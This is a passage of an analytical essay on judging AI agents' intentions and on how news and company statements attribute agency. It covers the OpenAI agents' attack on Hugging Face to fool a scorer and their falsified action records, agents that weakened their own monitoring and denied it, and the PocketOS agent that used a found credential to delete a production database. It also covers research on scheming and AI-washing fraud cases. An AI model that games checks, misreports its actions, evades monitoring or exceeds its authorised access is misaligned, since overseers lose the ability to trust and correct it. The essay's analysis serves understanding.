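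At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contain false records of actions or results, because the agents had been testing ways to mislead the scorer. The alterations the investigators found were small and obvious, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and subtler ones could remain. Cotra says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' written reasoning revealed these tests, because the agents wrote what they were about to try and then noted that it had worked. The written reasoning was therefore more reliable than the log of actions in these cases.

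A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but models mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30% of cases. The paper also cites a study in which models whose reasoning was monitored for cheating seemed to learn to leave their intentions out of it.

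Chain of thought is therefore better evidence that an agent had an intention it stated than that it lacked one it didn't mention. If an agent writes that it will search a particular site for details of the scorer and then does so, the text at least predicted the action. Agents wrote plenty of such text in July. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

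By contrast, the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people depends on what they didn't write. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and none did so. Another search found very little reasoning about avoiding human detection. These results are stronger evidence because the agents wrote openly about cheating and altering their records. One even speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. The agents seem unlikely to have been hiding a plan to deceive people while writing so freely about deceiving the scorer, though the transcripts can't rule it out.

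### Obstacles, changes and repetition

To support a claim of intent, an engineer can look for a written plan, check whether the behaviour changes when the goal or the obstacle changes, and check whether it recurs in other runs. OpenAI has some evidence about obstacles, because the 22% of benchmark tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

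The agents may have looked for another way to pass because they weren't making progress. But agents with hard tasks may also have worked for longer, which would give them more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed, so task difficulty may not have been the only cause.

Some individual agents also dropped plans that stopped being useful, as we would expect if the plans were means to an end. One had designed an experiment to send the board information about the scorer after an agent submitted its work. When its own turn came, it estimated that a more ambitious version had at least a 10% chance of spoiling its submission and would reveal little, so it abandoned the experiment. Another coordinator sent agents into Hugging Face to find out whether the company's systems were running the test programs. The agents found no connection,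 and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions from its commercial products, and the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the agent's set-up, but it doesn't identify the agents' goal. Because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the instructions together, it also doesn't show which caused the drop.

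A more direct experiment would be to tell the agents that the scorer doesn't read transcripts. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer, they should now submit their generated flags and leave the company alone. If they still attack it, they must have had another reason. This is the same kind of test as moving the cheese in Kenton and colleagues' mouse example. The investigators couldn't run such tests on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

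Repetition across 700 attackers is much weaker evidence than repetition across 700 independent cases, because nearly all the attackers were copies of one model with similar instructions, and they were reading the same messages. Patel says "it's like one guy, really". Cases that arose separately are more informative. For example, agents in the same experiments had started a different message board about five hours before the main one. In May, during training, an agent that needed an inaccessible protein database had left a note asking other agents to upload it.

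Training may have made some of this habitual. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. Cotra thinks the agents' eagerness to join message boards could be such a habit. But Cotra also thinks training couldn't have directly rewarded the whole plan, because the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face before. That is mostly right, although OpenAI reports that agents in training had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for files and create a repository. The agents' long effort to fool an imagined check is harder to explain as habit.

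The table compares four claims about what the agents intended.

| Claim | Written plans | Response to changes | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meant to pass by cheating | Common and explicit | Discussion centred on unsolved tasks | Many runs, with similar cases in training |
| They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer | Common, though software judged which motive came first | Activity fell when the attack revealed little, but many runs also ended then | Hundreds of agents, all using one board |
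| They meant to deceive people | Rare and weak | Untested | A few cases |
| They wanted to damage Hugging Face | None reported | One agent avoided deleting or restarting machines | None reported |

The first claim is well supported. The second is the best available explanation of the whole attack, but the experiment needed to support it is missing.

On the fourth claim, the agents broke in on purpose, and some knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But the investigators don't report that any agent wanted to harm Hugging Face. The harm seems to have been a side effect that the agents noticed or ignored, and occasionally tried to limit.

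### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote their paper a year before the attack to criticise research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took such moments as evidence of real language without checking how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and analysed every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

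Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including the use of anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire someone online to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, so they give the model credit for a person's contributions.

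Another fault is the lack of comparison conditions. Suppose researchers tell a model to complete a set of problems and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, they may report that it resists shutdown. But a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that threatening. The paper also criticizes researchers for seldom saying in advance what would count as scheming, and for using words such as "pretending" without showing that they apply. It compares a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own wishes.

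Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that a single example is enough when the concern is the worst case. This works for claims about capability, since one successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but they answer that it doesn't establish a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we need to see more calls to know which. Another reply is that the possible harm justifies accepting weaker evidence. They object that the stakes shouldn't affect our judgment of what happened. Both positions can be right, because a company can take precautions on weak evidence without describing it as strong.

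Their argument that obedience makes scheming less worrying is less convincing. They say the risk is smaller if models scheme only because someone told them to, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. But the agents in July had instructions to use only the named vulnerability, and they spent days doing something else.

Part of the criticism doesn't apply to the attack. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into breaking into a company, the impossible tasks were an accident, and the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's real servers. The investigators also gave totals and searched for counterexamples, so their case doesn't depend on a few striking quotations.

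But they had AI choose many of the examples and do most of the counting. The AI often adopted the agents' point of view, which is uncomfortably similar to the generosity of Washoe's trainers. The few comparisons available, such as OpenAI's test with its commercial set-up, don't isolate the motive for the attack. The categories of motive were also drawn up after the event, whereas Summerfield and colleagues would prefer a theory stated beforehand.

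Some agents may still have been following instructions from other agents. A quarter of the 100 recruits mentioned an assignment, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings. If an agent attacked because a coordinator told it to, the attack is little evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. This doesn't explain the coordinator's behaviour, though, because no person had told it to organise an attack.

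The METR and Redwood report's wording is also sometimes too generous. It describes "peer altruism" in agents that risked their own tasks to help others. One agent with a large budget left agreed to such an experiment after writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already disqualified itself. Agents clearly helped one another, often without any benefit to their own tasks, but an agent that already expects to fail gives up little by helping.

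### When human comparisons mislead

Cotra thinks it would be silly to avoid talking about agents' motives and goals. She argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models learn human concepts, such as sacrifice, from human text, and that further training on difficult tasks rewards them for pursuing goals creatively. She also cites the agents in July, which had hypotheses about the scorer and backup plans for fooling it. These are reasons to speak of goals, but not to think that an agent feels excited when it writes about a breakthrough in capital letters.

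She also says that the agents' drives are in many ways alien. Patel warns that human comparisons can make us underestimate how well AI systems could cooperate, and Cotra agrees that agents trained for the benefit of a group could be far more cooperative than people are. Developers could also train them to compete. Copies of one model are likely to make similar choices, so a conspiracy of 700 copies might be less likely to collapse because of an informer than one of 700 people, who have separate lives and interests.

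People are also puzzled that an agent would commit a crime to do well on a test. Patel asks why it would care when the evaluation didn't affect its training. Cotra replies that a model that tried only when it expected a training reward would be useless in ordinary work, so developers would discard it. The models they keep try hard in evaluations too. On this view, the agent's persistence can be explained without human-style ambition or fear of failure.

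The agents' lack of interest in people could also be misleading. A human burglar who ignored the police would seem reckless or stupid, but these models understand people well enough to give relationship advice. Cotra suspects that the agents focused on an automated scorer because the ExploitGym paper described one. She thinks that if they had read that humans checked the results, they would probably have made equally ambitious plans to deceive humans. Nobody has tested this prediction on the model that led the attack.

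### Two cases that OpenAI couldn't explain

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases with much less evidence about intent. ABC News (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

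Summerfield and colleagues point out that a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker knows the truth. The denial sounds like a cover-up, but the agent could have lost track of its earlier actions or misunderstood how they affected the monitoring. An innocent mistake would be much less likely if the transcript showed the agent correctly describing the change just before denying it.

Over-persistence and a wish to escape oversight also lead to different predictions about how an agent will treat monitoring. A merely persistent agent should remove monitoring when it gets in the way of the task, just as it would remove a faulty file, and leave it alone otherwise. An agent trying to escape oversight should weaken monitoring even when it blocks nothing and removing it takes extra time. Engineers could test this by giving an agent the same job many times, with monitoring that interferes with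 the task in only half the runs.

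## How news reports decide who acted

Most people learned about the Hugging Face attack from the news, about a month before outside investigators published their findings from the agents' transcripts. Reporters writing that week had OpenAI's announcement and could call experts. They had to choose a subject for each sentence about the attack, and readers naturally take the subject to be whoever acted.

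### From the company's statement to the headline

On 23 July, the Associated Press covered the attack in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). The report's first sentence describes an AI system that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own". Later, the reporters write that it "apparently decided on its own" to target Hugging Face. The headline attributes the claim to OpenAI, and "apparently" is a fair hedge because the reporters couldn't see how the choice had come about, but the story still depends on OpenAI's description of its own accident.

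The article's third paragraph mentions a test environment with "reduced guardrails" without saying who reduced them. Ten paragraphs later, the reporters add that humans at OpenAI had decided to turn off some safeguards. The article does contain the main facts about control, but someone who read only the top of it would think of the low guardrails as a condition of the test rather than a choice someone made.

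Company statements often name the software as the actor before a journalist reports on them. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, reproduces a post in which OpenAI wrote that AI agents had passed data from its training and testing work to other companies' services. The post may be accurate, but it leaves out who had connected the agents to those services. Anyone who paraphrases it will probably keep the agents as the subject without thinking about it.

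A headline about a disclosure can name a company without presenting it as the wrongdoer. Forlini's (2026) headline, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, presents the agents as misbehaving and OpenAI only as disclosing it.

Small differences in wording can also change which kind of human control a report describes. The summary of PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) says the hacking happened "without human supervision", which is a much more accurate description of July than the headline. People at OpenAI had given the agents a good deal of input by starting the runs and writing the instructions, but nobody who understood what the agents were doing was watching them.

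News reports sometimes credit a chatbot with a statement it didn't produce. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objects to an NBC News headline, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". According to the essay, the statement came from xAI, the company that built Grok.

A local paper would face the same choices if the shop's overnight agent sent its reply to 400 strangers on a mailing list.

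| Headline | What readers learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent spams 400 people | The software sent the message | Who ran it, and for what purpose |
| Shop spams 400 people | Which business is answerable | That nobody there chose to email the list |
| 400 people get email by mistake | That nobody wanted this | Who or what sent it |
| Shop's AI agent, left to clear inbox overnight, emails 400 strangers | Who ran it, its goal, and that it chose the means | Who could have stopped it |

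The last headline is only six words longer than the first, so reporters have room to name the operator, but they often don't know who it is.

### Measuring human-like language

Researchers have tried to count how often writers describe AI as they would a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, introduced an automatic measure because they could find no earlier one. It hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks a language model to guess what belongs in the gap. If the model expects "he" or "she", the wording suits a person, and if it expects "it", the wording suits a thing. The score for one sentence is

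*A* = ln(*P*<sub>human</sub> / *P*<sub>non-human</sub>),

where each *P* is the combined probability of the pronouns of that kind.

Suppose the sentence is "The system fooled its testers", and the model gives human pronouns a probability of 0.30 and non-human ones 0.10. The score is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. For "Engineers built the system", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives about −3.0. Real sentences about technology mostly score like the second. In a random sample that Cheng and colleagues used to check the measure, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to a non-human pronoun being about 27 times as likely as a human one.

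Researchers scored how human-like technology was made to seem in the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers, and in 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news stories that cited such papers. The news text scored higher. Scores for abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, but scores for news text did not rise significantly. In the news, the verbs most typical of high scores were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", while "develop", "use" and "build" were typical of low scores. The low-scoring verbs often have a company or an engineer as their subject and the system as their object, so the score probably partly reflects whom the writer named as the actor.

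AnthroScore, however, agrees poorly with human readers. For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025), students labeled sentences by hand and an academic reviewed every label. On a test set of research abstracts, AnthroScore's correlation with these labels was only 0.19, while the best model trained on the study's labels reached 0.52. That model had an advantage because AnthroScore wasn't trained on them, but 0.19 is low enough to make AnthroScore's rankings of individual texts doubtful. *AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) attributes some of the method's problems to hiding the word being scored and some to the increasingly human-like vocabulary of AI.

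Shardlow and colleagues also labelled 49 news articles, collected from BBC News, the *New York Times* and the *Register* in May and June 2023. They found some human-like description of AI in 88% of the articles. In 47%, at least one sentence was explicit, such as one in which a model "understands" or "knows" something. But only 7.3% of the sentences that made a claim were explicit. Another 17.2% were ambiguous, such as a sentence in which a model "learnt" something, because an expert would read "learnt" as a technical term.

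Human-like wording appeared in 88% of the news articles and, by the paper's own counts, 64% of the research abstracts. (The paper's summary gives 74% for the abstracts, which doesn't match.) Journalists look worse than researchers by this measure partly because articles are longer. An article had about 15 claims on average and an abstract about six, so an article was more likely to include at least one human-like sentence. The rates per sentence were almost the same, at 24.5% in the news and 22.7% in the abstracts. Explicitly human-like wording differed more, and was about two and a half times as common in the news.

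Researchers, too, increasingly describe AI in human terms. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a simplified AnthroScore and found at least one anthropomorphic sentence in 34% of abstracts in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024. A journalist who closely follows a paper's wording may therefore repeat some of this language.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 English-language outlets, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI appeared as a thinker or speaker in 3.22% of the sentences that mentioned it before the release and 2.33% afterwards. This fall is a little misleading, because coverage grew so much that the number of sentences presenting AI this way rose from 190 to 1,011. Someone reading general news would therefore have seen more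 of them. More than a fifth of the earlier ones also came from a single fad, stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

Two people classified samples of these sentences by how strongly each one humanised AI, and agreed on only about 60 to 65% of them. The one with a computer science background more often saw an ordinary technical term where the social scientist saw a comparison to humans.

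Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, come closest to distinguishing between acting and meaning to act. They started with 18,032 articles about AI from 2022 to 2024 and found 1,631 that centred on language models. Of these, 742 (45.5%) presented the technology as an agent, something that does things. Only 144 (8.8%) described it as having a mind, and none described it as having emotions or experiences. Reporters explicitly denied the technology's agency in only about 6% of the sentences that had a language model as their subject.

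All this material predates the agent incidents of 2026, and the studies measure how reports are worded, not whether the wording is accurate. "The agent refunded £30" and "Grok issues apology" would both count as agentic language, although the first would be true of the shop's agent. Only someone who knows how each system is controlled can tell which headline is wrong. The wording may also affect readers less than its critics assume. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found little or no immediate change in the views of people who read human-like descriptions of AI.

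### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described the misuse of its own model. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The famous figure comes from the report's statement, quoted on the web page *GTG-1002*, that the attackers could use AI "to execute 80–90% of tactical operations independently".

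News reports kept the percentage roughly the same but changed what it referred to. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) gave it as 80 to 90% of the "intrusion lifecycle", and Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) gave it as up to 90% of "intrusion activity". The original figure referred to tactical operations, which are steps in carrying out a plan and don't include choosing whom to attack. "Intrusion activity" could easily include that choice.

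The headlines also differ on who acted. In Anthropic's title, the AI orchestrates the campaign, and in Underhill's, it drives the campaign. In SecureWorld's, hackers use AI to automate their work, which identifies who started the campaign and set its goal. All three describe the same events and appeared within about a day of the report.

Even with the original wording, the share depends on what someone counts. Suppose software carried out 85 of an operation's 100 logged steps and people carried out the other 15. Sixty of the software's steps were near-identical checks. Each human step took 20 minutes, and each software step took one minute. People made five of the eight decisions that changed the operation's direction.

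| What is counted | Software | People | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every logged step | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Steps, with the 60 similar checks counted as one | 26 | 15 | 63% |
| Decisions that changed the operation's direction | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Minutes of work | 85 | 300 | 22% |

These numbers are invented, and the real campaign may have looked quite different. They show only that "85% AI" and "mostly directed by people" can describe the same operation.

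PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says in its full headline that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. One reason for caution is that Anthropic makes the model and also did the counting, and nobody can repeat the count without the logs. The 80-90% figure also sounds more precise than any count of "operations" is likely to be.

The software may have done a large share of the work even though people made the big decisions. If people would have needed 20 minutes for every step in the invented example, the software saved them 85% of the labour, which would matter a great deal to a group choosing how many organisations to attack. Anthropic's figure could therefore be right and important as a measure of work saved, but it is a poor measure of who was in charge. The report leaves little doubt that the attackers set the goal and used the software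 to pursue it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Unlike in the espionage case, the AI agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, apparently wasn't doing what its operators wanted. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a short account of what happened in late April 2026. The account is second-hand and comes from a consultancy with a case to argue, so the details need some caution.

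The company PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, which the business ran on, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

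Brinsa says most headlines called the agent an AI gone rogue. The agent had written a confession listing the rules it had broken, which must have made the story hard to resist.

Brinsa gives a more ordinary explanation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but it had also left a credential that could delete production data where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform required no second step. In his account, the credential let the agent do what the rules prohibited.

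That explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent tried it. Plenty of software could have run in that environment for years without opening an unrelated file to look for a way round an error. If Brinsa's account is right, the model chose the means against its instructions. A headline that named the agent as the actor was correct about the deletion, although "rogue" suggests more than that.

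The facts also don't show that the agent meant to destroy the company's database. It seems to have deleted the volume on purpose, to fix the credential problem, but it may not have registered what the volume held. The confession doesn't settle this, because a model that receives the rules and a description of the damage can write a fluent account of which rules it broke, whatever led to the deletion. The agent's output from just before it ran the command would be much better evidence.

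No person could have stopped it in nine seconds. The only effective limits were ones that somebody had to set up beforehand, such as a narrower credential, a confirmation step or backups kept elsewhere.

### When the operator or the vendor explains

A first report often changes when someone involved gives their own version, and that person usually has something at stake. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. The agent's operator later gave an account.

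An operator whose agent has attacked a stranger has a motive to play down their own instructions. Their account may still be true, but the persona file, the prompts and the transcript from around the time of the post are better evidence than the operator's memory. Even with those records, the answer may not be simple, because an operator can honestly say they never asked for an attack and still have written a persona that made one more likely, just as P10's saved remark about a school made a search for that school more likely.

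Amazon had the opposite motive when reports linked an outage at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, to Kiro, its AI coding tool. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. The company sells Kiro, so a user's mistake is better for its business than a mistake by the tool.

"User error" and "the AI did it" can both be true. An engineer can mistakenly give a tool more access than it needs, and the tool can then choose a destructive step that the engineer never asked for. Amazon's phrase, "user error", leaves open whether the tool made such a choice. To find out, a reporter would need to ask what the engineer requested, which commands the tool proposed, and whether anyone approved them.

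Companies don't always gain by blaming a person, though. The Associated Press quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said that OpenAI's investors interpret stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. OpenAI may therefore gain from an account in which its models did a lot, while Amazon may gain from one in which its tool did very little. So a reporter can't correct for a company's bias by always assuming that the software did less than the company claims.

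### The dispute over "rogue"

By August 2026, several writers were objecting to the word "rogue". In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) complains that coverage of the Hugging Face attack exaggerated the models' agency and downplayed or hid the role of the people who had trained and tested them. He quotes an OpenAI job advertisement for work on "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can collaborate with other agents. The agents in the July attack showed all of these traits. He also notes that the *New York Times* wrote of "peer pressure" among the models without mentioning that AI companies deliberately train them for long tasks.

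Breunig grants that the attack was surprising. He was surprised by the channel the agents found for passing messages, but not that they divided up the work once they could communicate.

Glyn Moody makes a similar complaint in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), where he calls "rogue" a form of anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait and hides important issues. He still takes the danger seriously, and much of his article describes unauthorised actions by agents, including a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent invented human identities to help get malicious code into a public software project. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also objects to "escape" and "hallucinate", and argues that such language is convenient for AI companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility.

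Other critics think there was nothing to rebel against. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, says that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that its way out was to cheat. The article's web title nevertheless refers to "OpenAI's rogue agent". *Cybernetic Forests' Models Don't Go Rogue* says that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. This is nearly right, but it has little bearing on who chose the target, because a single model can also choose one.

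The main reply to Scientific American came from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming in AI systems. He said that agents had repeatedly taken routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful, and that companies still can't prevent this despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Breunig says the agents' habits and opportunities came from people, while Hobbhahn says the agents picked the particular route. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent, switched off its safeguards and accidentally gave it some impossible tasks, but none of its staff picked Hugging Face. A news report could include all of that in two sentences.

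Someone might have foreseen the attack. Breunig quotes an OpenAI post from a few days afterwards, before the full story was known, about a new model that often kept trying when something blocked it, "including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox". OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of behaviour by then, so an escape should not have been a great surprise, even if nobody had predicted the target.

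The word "rogue" can mean that an agent disobeyed, that nobody could control it, or that it had turned against people. The incidents differ on these points.

| Incident | Who set the goal? | Did the agent break its operator's instructions? | What had people done to make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The attackers | Not as far as is known | Chose the targets and ran the software |
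| PocketOS | Presumably someone at the company | Yes, in Brinsa's account | Left a powerful credential within reach, with no confirmation step |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Yes | Trained the model to persist and switched off safeguards |

"Rogue" describes the agents in the PocketOS and Hugging Face cases accurately if it means only disobedient, but not if it means hostile, since there is no good evidence that they wanted to hurt anyone. Most readers probably hear both meanings, as Stokel-Walker suggests, so reporters have good reason to write "broke its instructions" when that is what they know.

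Some of the critics' claims also need correcting. Brinsa argues that software gets its power from people, who give it access. That works for PocketOS, where the credential was the company's own. It works less well for Hugging Face, where the agents used stolen credentials that OpenAI had never given them. Brinsa also reports a remark by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. The Hugging Face transcripts don't fit that pattern, because those agents ignored their instruction to stick to one vulnerability.

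Higgins goes furthest, writing that AI can't think for itself, "nor can it take independent actions". If "independent" means free of any human influence, this is true of every program, so it doesn't help distinguish a fixed script from an agent that changes its plan. If it means that no person selected the action, the claim is false. Higgins himself reports that OpenAI's agents turned to hacking when they had trouble collecting data from websites, and that they acted in ways the company hadn't predicted. The people who had asked for the data didn't select those actions.

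His better argument is about the word "rogue", which he says implies independently deciding to do something prohibited. He sees no evidence that OpenAI had prohibited hacking in the data-collection incidents. If OpenAI hadn't, the agents broke none of its rules, and OpenAI is to blame for the missing rule. But his main evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of how agents had used the internet. The post doesn't cover what the agents' instructions allowed.

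Higgins also thinks an easy solution was to tell the agents to find the information without getting into private servers. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but instructions weren't enough in the other cases. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had a written limit on what they could target. A company that relied on instructions alone would be poorly protected against an agent that finds its own way around an obstacle.

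## What investors take as evidence of autonomy

Investors often have to judge an AI agent without seeing its code or logs. They usually have a demonstration, the word "agent" in the pitch, a claimed automation rate and a small payroll. A company could easily supply all four even if its product didn't run by itself.

### What the cues cost to fake

A demonstration only has to work a few times, so people can fake one with little labour. Secretly filling in 20 test orders at five minutes each takes less than two hours. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a promotional video in which a prototype truck from Nikola seemed to drive down a road. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, the truck was rolling downhill. Anyone the video fooled inferred that the truck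 was moving under its own power, much as Tremoulet and Feldman's viewers saw a shape as alive when nothing visible had pushed it.

Any company can call its product an agent, because the term has no agreed definition. A company can keep its payroll small nearly as easily while still relying on human labour, because contractors and a supplier's workers don't count as employees. Its bills for outside labour would be more informative, but a founder who wants to hide that labour is unlikely to volunteer them.

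An automation rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company decides which people's help to count. The owner of the shop with the overnight email agent could truthfully say that 99% of replies went out without her, even if she paid her cousin to write them.

### Agent washing

Agent washing is selling ordinary automation or hidden human work as an autonomous AI agent. The technology consultancy Gartner (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for rebranding existing products such as chatbots and AI assistants that lack substantial agentic capabilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of vendors selling agentic AI were real.

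Gartner didn't name the 130 vendors, explain how it counted them or define "substantial" in its announcement. It also sells advice to the buyers it is warning. The estimate may still be roughly right, but it is an old judgment by a consultant. Gartner argued at the time that models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals by themselves, and models have improved a lot since. Gartner (2026) was still warning supply chain managers about agent washing in May of that year, but no newer count seems to have replaced the 130.

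Figures on how many companies use agents have a similar problem, because a firm whose supplier had renamed its chatbot an "agent" could honestly count itself as using one. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 360 IT leaders, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts the share of organisations that have deployed agents at 17%. These figures don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

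A mislabelled product can still be useful. Gartner recommends ordinary automation for routine work and says many tasks sold as agentic don't need an agent. The label matters more to investors, who may be paying for the prospect of sales growing faster than labour costs, because if people do the work, each new customer adds to the wage bill.

### Presto's two meanings of "intervention"

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order that Presto accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes how the system worked. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India then read the text and entered every order, and the software read back a confirmation. In a more advanced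 version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Between October 2022 and May 2023, however, Presto claimed in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so the rate could be that high even if workers overseas entered every order. In December 2023, Presto reported that its own technology averaged only 85%, even by this definition.

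Presto's other advertised figure, an "automated order completion" rate of 95 to 99%, came from restaurants that used another company's technology. Presto hadn't verified the figure, and the SEC's order doesn't give the actual amount of human help involved. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the zero for Presto's first version, although both carried the name Presto Voice.

Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was telling investors its accuracy was above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". The software was transcribing the speech, but it was not entering the orders. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed that the published rates counted any human intervention, and learned how much of the work people were doing only from a November 2023 filing.

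Investors put about $55.5 million into the deal that took Presto public in September 2022, and another $9.5 million into the company in May 2023. Presto corrected its disclosures only after learning that the SEC was investigating. The SEC took the company's finances into account and ordered it to stop breaking the rules, but didn't fine it.

### Nate's VIP list

The claims against Nate, a shopping app, are more serious, but no court has yet ruled on them. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty to fraud. In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. A hearing on its progress is set for 5 November.

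Nate promised to complete checkout at any online shop after a single tap. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that in early 2020 an employee of one investor asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the customers and sites that mattered most. According to the SEC, contract workers were then completing virtually all orders by hand. The investor put in $4 million five weeks later. In June 2021 a Nate employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero", and the company closed another funding round the same month. Nate raised more than $42 million in total.

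The investor's employee had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them the email addresses of "VIP" investors so that workers could promptly complete those investors' later orders. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the announcement of criminal charges from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also alleges that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard of automation rates and told employees the rates were a trade secret. Most of Nate's staff therefore couldn't have corrected an investor who overestimated how much was automated.

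A trial with many simultaneous orders would have had a better chance of exposing hidden human workers, who can complete only so many at once. Kenton and colleagues' test, which looks for software that adapts when circumstances change, isn't enough here because a hidden worker adapts too. The table gives the likely results of two trials of a shopping app.

| Who or what completes the order | The retailer redesigns its page | A thousand orders arrive at once |
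|---|---|---|
| Hidden workers | Orders go through | Long delays |
| Scripted bots | Orders fail on that site | Orders go through |
| A working AI agent | Orders go through | Orders go through |

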